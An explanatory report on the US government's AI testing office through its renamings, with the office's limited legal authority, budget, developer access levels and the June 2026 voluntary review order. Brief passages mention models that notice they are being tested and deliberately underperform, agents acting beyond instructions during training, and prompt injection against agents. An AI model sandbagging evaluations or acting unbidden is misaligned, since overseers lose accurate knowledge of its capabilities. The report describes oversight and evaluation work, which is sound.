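# The US AI Safety Institute and industry advisory bodies: what they can and cannot do

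## The bodies and how they came about

A small office in the US Department of Commerce tests the most capable AI models, some of them before the public can use them. It has had three names since 2023: the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), then from June 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Here, "the institute" refers to all three, with the name used at the time given where a date matters. Companies work with it voluntarily and may decline to let it examine a new model.

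The institute is one of several bodies that bring AI companies and officials together. The others are a research consortium, advisory committees and task forces. They are easy to confuse, partly because the institute and the consortium have each changed names twice since June 2025. They differ in who sits on them and what happens to their work.

### Frontier models and tests before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary two years later. Because these models are general-purpose, one that helps a programmer find a flaw in her own code can also help an intruder find one in somebody else's. Developers, the companies that train frontier models, therefore add safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. An executive order of 2 June 2026,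 published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a narrower official category, the covered frontier model, which is a frontier model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set under the order.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities or safeguards before its public release. The testers give the model tasks with results they can check. For example, they might give it a program with a known security hole and record whether it finds the hole, whether it can exploit it, and how much help it needs. To learn what the model could do for a malicious user, they need a version with the safeguards lowered, because a refusal would hide the skill. They test the safeguards themselves on the version the public will get, by trying to get around its refusals.

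Developers "frequently" hand over models in the first condition, according to the press release in which CAISI announced new testing agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still unreleased models. That total combines assessments made before and after launch, so the number of pre-deployment tests is lower but otherwise unknown.

Tests after release depend less on the developer's goodwill. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, so anyone can download the files needed to run it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's official web page, lists a similar assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI did not have to ask either company for a copy. Before release, only the developer has copies of a model,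 so testers see what the developer chooses to show them.

The most obvious reason for a government to have its own testers is that it would otherwise have to take developers' word for what their own tests show. Some developers also bring in outside evaluation firms, but the largest companies can limit what those firms see and can dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*. Judging whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work may also take knowledge that governments keep classified, and CAISI's agreements allow for tests in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of government taking part.

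Early warning of a model with advanced hacking abilities also gives officials time to protect their own networks. In the spring of 2026, according to the federal technology news site MeriTalk, Anthropic confirmed that it had been talking to US officials about one such model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The Associated Press compares all this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. The comparison is useful because it separates three jobs that people tend to group together as "testing". The institute tests models when it has access to them. It has published results at times, though by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research. Its task list includes helping industry write voluntary standards, but not setting mandatory ones.

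### Four kinds of body

A testing office, such as the US AI Safety Institute, employs its own scientists to examine models. It determines whether a particular model can do a given thing, or whether a given method gets past its safeguards.

A research consortium pools the knowledge of outside organisations, including companies, on shared technical problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, runs one. It started in 2024 with about 200 partners and grew to about 280, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Its members work on measurement methods and do not issue verdicts on models.

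In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten practices for incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do things during training or testing that nobody told them to do. All ten are voluntary, including the ninth, which is to notify the government. Members of the consortium's Task Group 8 commented on the text, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Their comments are one of the few visible signs of the consortium's work, which is hard to judge from outside. FedScoop found in May that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

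An advisory committee includes people from outside government and gives advice that officials are free to ignore. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) sets rules on the charter, balance and openness of such committees. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from one of them, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A committee of this kind can do its work without ever handling an AI model directly, and its influence depends on who reads its reports.

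A task force of officials brings together people from several agencies to coordinate their work. The institute convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members come from across government and give feedback on evaluations. A much more senior task force is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Cabinet members and agency heads fill most of its seats, but it doesn't fit the category perfectly because it also has two external participants, according to Hindustan Times in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. They are the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first "AI czar". Sacks also sits on the President's technology advisory council, so he belongs to two of the four kinds of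 body.

### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced AISI in November 2023. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* traces it to Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and describes its mission as leading US efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, which was founded in 1901, keeps the country's official time and is known for its encryption standards. NIST measures things and persuades industry to adopt common methods, but it does not regulate. AISI therefore inherited a good reputation among engineers but no inspection powers.

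In August 2024, AISI announced its first agreements with developers, which covered research and testing with OpenAI and Anthropic. Before it was renamed, the office also ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to NIST's list of the office's work.

In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". NIST (2025) told its staff and partners the same month that the office would stay where it was.

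The new name came with a list of six tasks, which shows the change of emphasis more clearly than the speeches do. CAISI was to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Three of the tasks concern other countries. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, search adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task that would have been unusual for a safety institute.

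The change of June 2025 altered the institute's work less than the rhetoric suggests, at least for American frontier models. CAISI kept the two agreements of 2024, though it renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The institute tested models before release, with the developer's consent, under both names. The narrower focus also has an advantage, since a measurement agency can measure whether a model can break into a computer. But the institute no longer claims to cover AI safety as a whole, and harms that are diffuse or hard to demonstrate now have a weaker place in its mandate.

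The consortium was renamed a year later. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with the stated purpose of supporting "safe and trustworthy AI". On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and gave its new focus as "AI innovation and adoption", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Here too, the change is smaller than the new name suggests, because of the six task groups that NIST set up, one deals with risks and impacts and another with chemical and biological security.

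The most recent renaming was prompted by an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, but its exact date is unclear. The order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one because the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, though it also asks for a proposed new definition within 60 days. A CAISSI evaluation of a "super intelligence" system is therefore an evaluation of an AI system, and the term does not imply that the system is more intelligent than people.

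The order does not mention the institute, as the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* confirms. By the afternoon of 30 September, NIST had retitled its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, but it seems to have issued no dated notice of the institute's renaming. The press was still using the name CAISI in August. CAISSI was in use by 12 October, in a Reuters report that CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The first dated official document to use the new name appears to be the 16 October guidance on agent incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The institute was therefore most likely renamed between 29 September and 12 October 2026.

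The new name puts innovation ahead of standards and keeps the letters "AI" in the acronym, where they now stand for "Advancing Innovation". Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have given "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The tasks hardly changed, whereas the 2025 renaming came with a new mandate. On 24 November 2026, NIST's page for CAISSI listed the same six tasks as in June 2025 in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

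The institute, CAISSI, still appears to be part of NIST, although the Associated Press called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department" on 8 November 2026. The October guidance lists its first author as "NIST CAISSI", and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, from November, describes the centre as NIST's own. The same Associated Press article reports that the head of the office's "parent institute" is also its acting director. That is Arvind Raman, who already led the Commerce office above the institute when he became acting director in August, according to Financial Express's *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

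The institute remains part of NIST, so "independent" looks like loose wording. Its formal place in NIST may matter less than it did, however, because two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff have recently been reporting informally to a White House office.

### The bodies in December 2026

The latest evidence for most of these bodies dates from November 2026. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to deliver a report to the President, so the report is due on 1 February 2027 at the earliest, counting from the day of the announcement.

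| Body | Kind | Who sits on it | Who created it | Does it still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute (AISI, then CAISI, now CAISSI) | Testing office | Federal staff; the head of NIST is acting director | The Biden administration, 2023 | Yes, inside NIST |
| NIST's consortium (AI Safety Institute Consortium, then AI Consortium; also "SI Consortium" since October 2026) | Research consortium | Companies, universities and other organisations; about 280 members at its reported peak | NIST, on the Biden administration's instruction; launched in 2024 | Yes; in November NIST was planning further work for Task Group 8 |
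| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Advisory committee | Advisers from outside government, among them David Sacks | The President | Yes; Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from it |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Task force of officials | Experts from several federal agencies | The institute | Probably; CAISI described it as active in May 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Task force, mostly of officials | Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton (chair), three vice chairs, cabinet members, two outside participants | President Trump, October 2026 | Yes; its report is due in 2027 |

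## What the institute is allowed and equipped to do

A body's mandate is the set of tasks that somebody above it has assigned. Its authority is the legal power to make others do something, such as hand over a model or delay its release. Its capacity is the staff, technical expertise, computing and money it has. People often confuse the three. If an official says an office is responsible for testing dangerous AI, a listener may well assume that the office can obtain the AI and do something about the danger.

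The institute has a broad mandate, little capacity and no authority over developers. The National Weather Service also has limited authority. It has a mandate to warn of hurricanes, and the satellites and forecasters to do so, but it cannot evacuate a town. This rarely matters, because mayors and governors can, and they have good reason to believe the forecast. It is much less clear who would act on a warning from the institute.

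### Four documents in under two years

President Biden set the first tasks on 30 October 2023 in an executive order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including supplements on generative AI to two existing NIST frameworks, one on managing AI risks and one on secure software. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and write procedures for developers to red-team their own systems. Red-teaming means searching a system for flaws in a structured way, usually by attacking it as an adversary would.

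Section 4.2 went further by imposing obligations on companies. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Secretary to require companies building the largest models to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

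The power to require these reports belonged to the Secretary, not the institute. NIST's role was to write the testing guidance that the reports would draw on. Section 4.2 allowed the Secretary only to demand information, and it contained no procedure for holding back a model with alarming results.

A note in the U.S. Code records that the order was revoked on 20 January 2025. The revocation also ended the instruction to demand reports. NIST's guidance was less vulnerable because following it had always been voluntary. By that month, NIST (2025) had issued final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards, plus a draft on how developers can keep people from misusing powerful models.

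The institute got a detailed mandate only in October 2024, when Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He made AISI the government's main point of contact for developers on voluntary testing, before and after release, and told it to lead the unclassified tests. These were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, "system autonomy" (what a model might do without a person directing it) and, where appropriate, risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. He assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. Agencies that wanted to use an AI system for national security would judge its suitability themselves.

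AISI had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The president could give his own agency this mandate and a deadline, but AISI had no authority to compel developers and could complete the task only if they agreed to give it access to their models.

The memorandum required any other federal agency that tested AI systems to send AISI the results within 30 days. This was its only firm requirement to give AISI anything. AISI had to report to the President at least once a year on what the assessments had found, whether the models needed fixing, whether the fixes worked and how good the tests were.

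The memorandum's standing has been uncertain since January 2025. Biden issued it to carry out part of his 2023 order. Trump revoked that order and three days later called for a review of actions taken under it, as NIST notes in its list of AI mandates.

The mandate that Lutnick announced in June 2025 omitted some of the memorandum's content. CAISI's six tasks, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), do not include the yearly report to the President or any work on civil rights. Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks do not include autonomy, although he introduces them with "such as", so the list may not be complete. CAISI remained the main point of contact for testing and joint research, but the statement now describes it as "industry's" point of contact.

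Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, objected to that last change. AISI's stated mission had included collaboration with universities and civil society, and Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argued that CAISI had turned away from it. But she also traced the narrowing to the Biden years. In November 2023, at the first workshop on setting up AISI, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked for all the groups to cover civil society's concerns. Instead, the society group became one on safety and security. Oduro was a disappointed participant, but her account suggests that the change of president explains only part of the shift.

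The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gave CAISI many more tasks. CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. It was to help intelligence agencies gather information on foreign AI projects and write an assurance standard, and to help the Pentagon's research agency with a programme on explaining and controlling how AI systems behave. It was also to write evaluation guidelines for federal agencies, hold at least two meetings a year on evaluation methods, prepare responders for AI incidents and join a hackathon.

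All of these appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". The law firm McDermott Will & Emery described them as nonbinding policy goals in its summary, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the passage on frontier evaluations but thought the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did. The plan is more definite about the release of models. In a passage encouraging open models, it calls the decision of whether and how to release one "fundamentally up to the developer".

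The mandate grew over these 21 months in every area except civil rights and, perhaps, autonomy. According to CNA, the institute has since gained a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. But the whole mandate rests on documents that a president or a secretary can withdraw. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that Congress had not written the institute's responsibilities into law.

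### What Congress lets NIST do

A president can tell an agency how to use its statutory powers but cannot give it new ones by executive order. To find out what authority the institute could have, one therefore has to look at the statutes of NIST, its parent. (Where they mention "the Institute", they mean NIST.)

The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) establishes NIST as "a science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". As of February 2026, the same section lets the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, "take all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". That phrase is hard to read as a power to command developers, though it is the obvious place to look for one, because the functions listed after it begin with assisting industry to develop technology and procedures.

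Section 278h-1 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code is devoted to NIST's work on AI. Congress enacted it in January 2021, almost three years before AISI existed, but it covers much of what the institute does. NIST may research the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their resistance to attack, and may develop benchmarks and auditing methods. It may also sign contracts and cooperative research agreements. Since a 2022 amendment, it may set up testbeds to study the conditions in which AI systems fail or malfunction. These powers give the institute a reasonable statutory basis for testing a model that a developer has agreed to share.

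The institute has no legal power to test a model against the developer's will. Section 278h-1 contains no power to inspect a company, demand documents, license a model, order a change or impose a fine. The risk management framework that it directs NIST to write must be voluntary and may not require anyone to use particular technology products. The U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence*, a provision of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, directed NIST to expand its scientific staff and keep supporting standards for safe and trustworthy AI, but did not make it a regulator.

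The institute lacks authority because these laws do not grant it. Even a Commerce Secretary who wanted the institute to license frontier models could not give it that power under them.

### Work that needs no power over developers

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. News From The States reported that, without federal rules for AI, companies often turn to the framework for a common vocabulary. A firm can explain its precautions to a customer more easily by citing a known framework than by inventing one.

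Legislatures and regulators can also give a voluntary document legal force. *Incentives or Obligations?*, which Fryc wrote for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes how state legislatures have begun to write NIST's framework into their AI laws. A company covered by such a law has a legal reason to follow NIST's advice, though the obligation comes from the state. Biden's 2023 order envisaged a federal version. The Department of Homeland Security was to work NIST's framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and agencies with authority over those sectors were then to take steps to make the guidelines mandatory. The order's revocation ended that plan as well, but Congress or a regulator could try it again. Having lawmakers or regulators adopt its guidance is probably the most realistic way for a measurement laboratory to affect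 what companies must do.

In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. ExecutiveGov listed its priorities as industry-led standards for agents, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank, for instance, needs to know whose agent is requesting a transfer and what the owner has allowed it to do. CAISI asked the public for evidence on threats and safeguards by 9 March, and the laboratory took comments on identity and authorisation until 2 April. A trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, had already warned that attackers could manipulate agents by planting instructions in the material they read, and that an early mistake in an automated process could spread through the rest. Companies have commercial reasons to want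 standards, since customers won't give an agent much access if they can't tell who controls it. But companies may be less willing to accept standards that slow down a product.

The government also has influence as a customer. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try generative AI tools. According to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026), CAISI is to supply ways of measuring how reliable and secure the tools are in an agency's daily work, guidelines for assessing them before and after deployment, and other help with procurement.

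In this agreement, "pre-deployment" means before an agency starts using a tool, even though the public may have been using the same model for months. Testing whether a model does an agency's work well is also different from testing whether it is dangerous, because a model can be excellent at summarising benefit claims and also be able to help someone break into a hospital's network. Still, agencies can refuse a product without having regulatory power over its developer, so a developer could lose a federal contract if GSA or another agency chose to act on CAISI's measurements.

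### Money, people and computing

The institute's regular budget is $10 million a year, but it had about $15 million available in fiscal 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million that year, the same as in each of the two previous years. The Associated Press was still reporting $10 million a year in November 2026. Transformer's July figure of about $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology upgrades at federal agencies. Without new money from Congress, the total falls back to $10 million when the loan runs out.

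The institute's regular budget stayed at $10 million while the Action Plan added to its duties. That is about 11 percent of the $93.7 million that Section 278h-1 authorised for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, the last year for which it specifies an amount. The authorisation covered far more than the institute, and it only permitted spending. Congress has to provide the money separately.

If each employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits and overheads, which may be low for this field, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing, travel or outside experts. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector and that he hoped to attract them for limited "tours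 of duty". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought the office needed closer to $100 million a year, although he admitted that nobody could yet know exactly. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, also argued for more capacity and approved of the office's focus. There is much more disagreement about what authority the office should have.

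The office has had more expertise than its budget would suggest. Transformer reported a widespread view that it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 are further evidence of its technical ability.

But that reputation dates from before the autumn. In April, the institute had a director for only a few days. His successor resigned within months, and the Associated Press mentions other departures without giving a number. CNA reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. They could keep working on the same evaluations from there. If they don't, losing three senior people at once will weaken the institute, which is small and could not replace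 them quickly even with more money.

The institute's computing capacity is harder to assess. Outside testers can often query a closed model on the developer's own machines, which saves them the cost of hardware but leaves them dependent on the developer. They have to run an open-weight model like DeepSeek V4 Pro on machines they own or rent. Both Biden's 2023 order and the Action Plan relied heavily on the Department of Energy for large testing facilities, and Biden's 2024 memorandum assigned that department the infrastructure for classified tests of nuclear risks. The institute probably has enough computing power to test individual models, since it has done so repeatedly, but it probably could not test every significant update from every large developer on its present budget.

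### If the institute found a dangerous model

Suppose a developer has voluntarily given the institute a model that the developer plans to release in a week. The institute concludes that the model could break into hospital networks with little human help and that its safeguards are easy to get around.

The institute could warn a developer that its model is dangerous. Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, if AISI or another agency found that a model could be used "to harm public safety significantly", AISI was to share the finding with the developer, along with any recommendations for reducing the risk. The provision sets no deadline for a reply and no consequence for ignoring the advice. Whether or not the memorandum still applies, officials need no special authority to warn a company, and a responsible developer might well delay the model's release in response.

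The institute could also warn the rest of the government, since one of its six tasks is coordinating with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Warning them early may be the most valuable thing it could do, because it would help even if the developer went ahead with the release.

Section 278i of Title 15 requires NIST's director to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" about all of the agency's activities. This duty doesn't depend on any developer's consent. But it falls on the director, so the institute's scientists cannot use it to bypass him, and the section does not specify how soon he must report a particular finding.

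Telling the public is more difficult. Section 278h-1 does not forbid NIST to publish test results, although a testing agreement may restrict what it can reveal. The practical obstacle is political, because the institute's superiors can forbid publication even when the statute permits it. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

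Finally, the institute could advise federal agencies not to buy the model and write guidance for other developers with the same problem, though the guidance would take far longer than a week.

The institute could not order the developer to delay releasing the model, require better safeguards, demand a corrected version for another test, fine the company for going ahead, or recall the model afterwards. Doubling its budget would let it support its warning with better evidence but would not give it any of these powers.

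Other parts of the government have stronger powers, including the Commerce Department, to which the institute belongs. In 2026 the department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the model in question only days earlier, according to Transformer, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

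## What developers give access to, and on what terms

The institute cannot require developers to provide a model, so it can learn only as much about an unreleased one as the developer allows. Access, meaning what a developer lets an outside tester see and use, varies. Two companies can both truthfully say that the government tests their models, even if one has provided a login and the other a copy of the model.

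### Six levels of access

The levels run roughly from least to most revealing. A developer can skip some, for instance by sharing internal documents but never the weights.

At the lowest level of access, testers use the same chat window or API as paying customers. They can learn what an ordinary user can get out of the product, but not before the public does. The model can also refuse requests it is able to fulfill, which hides its abilities from testers. The developer can usually read the testers' questions, which is a problem if the questions contain secrets.

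Testing an early version shows what the public will soon be able to do with a model, and gives officials time to start repairing their own systems. But developers keep changing a model until its release, so a test six weeks before launch may understate what the finished model can do, or miss a weakness that a late change introduced. Testers need to know how their version differs from the one customers will get, and they have to rely on the developer to tell them.

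Testers who get a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed can measure what the model is able to do, including tasks it would normally refuse. That matters most if somebody later steals the model or finds a way around its refusals. This version doesn't show how hard the safeguards are to defeat, so testers who have only this version might report that a model is excellent at hacking without knowing whether any customer could use that ability.

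The next level is access to the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can help testers distinguish failures that look the same from outside. If a model fails to break into a practice server, its reasoning may show that it misread an error message, in which case another attempt might succeed. Or it may show that the model remarked that this was probably a test and then made only a half-hearted effort. But the written steps are an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, so innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

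Internal documents give testers information they cannot get by prompting the model, such as what the developer's own tests found, whether earlier versions misbehaved during training, and how well the company protects the weights from theft. Testers can also use the documents to compare their results with the developer's and investigate any large difference. But the developer chooses which documents to share, and an outsider may not notice what is missing.

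Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, as often as their budget allows, without the developer watching. They can study its internal activity directly, and they can train it further on dangerous material, as a thief might, to see how quickly it improves. But they can't learn from the weights alone how the developer trained the model, or how the finished product behaves if the developer runs separate filters around it. The weights are also what a developer is most afraid of losing, and keeping a copy in a government laboratory adds to the risk of theft.

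The institute can have its deepest technical access to Chinese models even when it knows very little about how they were made. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights, but not DeepSeek's internal documents.

Deeper access is hard to negotiate partly because both sides have secrets. The developer wants to protect its model, and the government may not want a company's engineers to read its test questions on chemical weapons. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. In principle, such methods could let both sides see the test scores without seeing each other's material. That would remove one good reason for refusing access, but it would not help with a company that simply prefers not to be examined.

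### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

AISI's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In May 2026 a spokesperson described both partnerships as "ongoing" and said they now reflected "updated MOUs", as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what the parties intend to do and is usually not legally binding.

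It is unclear what the update changed, because CAISI said only that the new versions reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul noted in *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* that officials had not disclosed which models they had tested or what they had renegotiated. Lutnick's directives put national security first, so the new testing terms probably give it more weight too, though this is a guess.

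The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which CAISI announced on 5 May 2026, are somewhat better documented. They provide for evaluations before and after release, and for research. Testing after release is useful because developers update their models and users find tricks that nobody thought of in the laboratory. CAISI and the developers also share information. In its announcement, CAISI described the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to fix what the testers find.

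On the scale above, the announcement confirms access to early versions and to versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but does not mention the models' reasoning, internal documents or weights. Testers may still receive some of these, and the provision for classified settings suggests that they sometimes come close to having access to the weights. A computer on a sealed government network cannot send questions to a developer's ordinary servers, so either somebody has to put a copy of the model on the secure network or the developer has to run one on machines the government has approved for secret work.

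At least some developers have used the arrangement for important models. Jurnalul reported that OpenAI had confirmed giving the government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before releasing it publicly. Microsoft expected the evaluations to help it spot risks in its Copilot assistant early, including AI-assisted cyberattacks. Government testers can tell a company things it could not easily find out by itself, especially about weapons, which is a fairly good commercial reason to cooperate.

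Anthropic kept its agreement through an open conflict with the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Technical cooperation may be robust enough to survive a bad political relationship, or Anthropic may have wanted to avoid giving the government another grievance. The public record doesn't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

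A developer that signs with CAISI may also deal with other agencies. Members of the TRAINS Taskforce regularly comment on CAISI's evaluations, and evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests. CAISI is a small office and cannot employ a specialist in every kind of weapon, so it makes sense to involve other agencies. But it matters to developers which agencies these are. Anthropic, for example, might have objected to evaluators from the Pentagon. CAISI did not specify in its announcement whether a company can object to a particular agency, or whether the taskforce's members handle the models or only discuss the results.

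CAISI also did not announce how long testers may keep a model, whether they may publish their findings without the developer's consent, or how either side can leave the agreement. All three terms could determine how useful the testing is. Some tests of AI agents run for days, so a team with one week can make only a few attempts and may miss a dangerous ability that appears only after many. A right to publish gives a developer a reason to fix problems even if the testers never use it. A company that can withdraw at a day's notice can do so when the results start to look bad. According to CAISI, the agreements "were drafted with the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". Flexibility is sensible in a field that changes every few months, but it may also mean that the agreements commit the developers to very little.

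### The executive order of June 2026

The May agreements came a day after reports that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the Trump administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. The White House then prepared an executive order and invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed the order in late May. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the postponed draft, and the review in it is voluntary.

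Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, gave three cabinet members 60 days to set up the review. They were the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The order gives NIST no other role in the review and does not mention CAISI.

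The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how good a model is at hacking and related tasks. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. NIST is not on this shorter list. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray highlighted the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

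The secrecy is a change from Biden's order, under which a company could compare its own training run with a published number of arithmetic operations. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified process with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act. Secret tests are harder to game, because developers who knew the questions could train their models on them, or train their models to fail them. A test of hacking ability also measures the danger more directly than the amount of computing does. But these are better reasons for hiding the questions than for hiding the threshold, and a developer that knows neither cannot tell whether its next model meets the threshold.

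The order deals with that problem through a voluntary framework that the agencies had to design "with AI developers". The framework's first function is to let a company find out from the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.

If it is, the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe it simply as a window before release. These partners are organisations that get the model ahead of the public so they can strengthen their defences. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to some banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everybody on 1 April. The government's access could begin on 30 January, 61 days before the public release. The order is unclear about when the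 30 days would start if the developer planned to skip the partners and go straight to the public.

The order also makes thirty days a maximum and sets no minimum, so a developer could offer access the day before its partners get the model and still comply. The developer does not have to wait for a result either.

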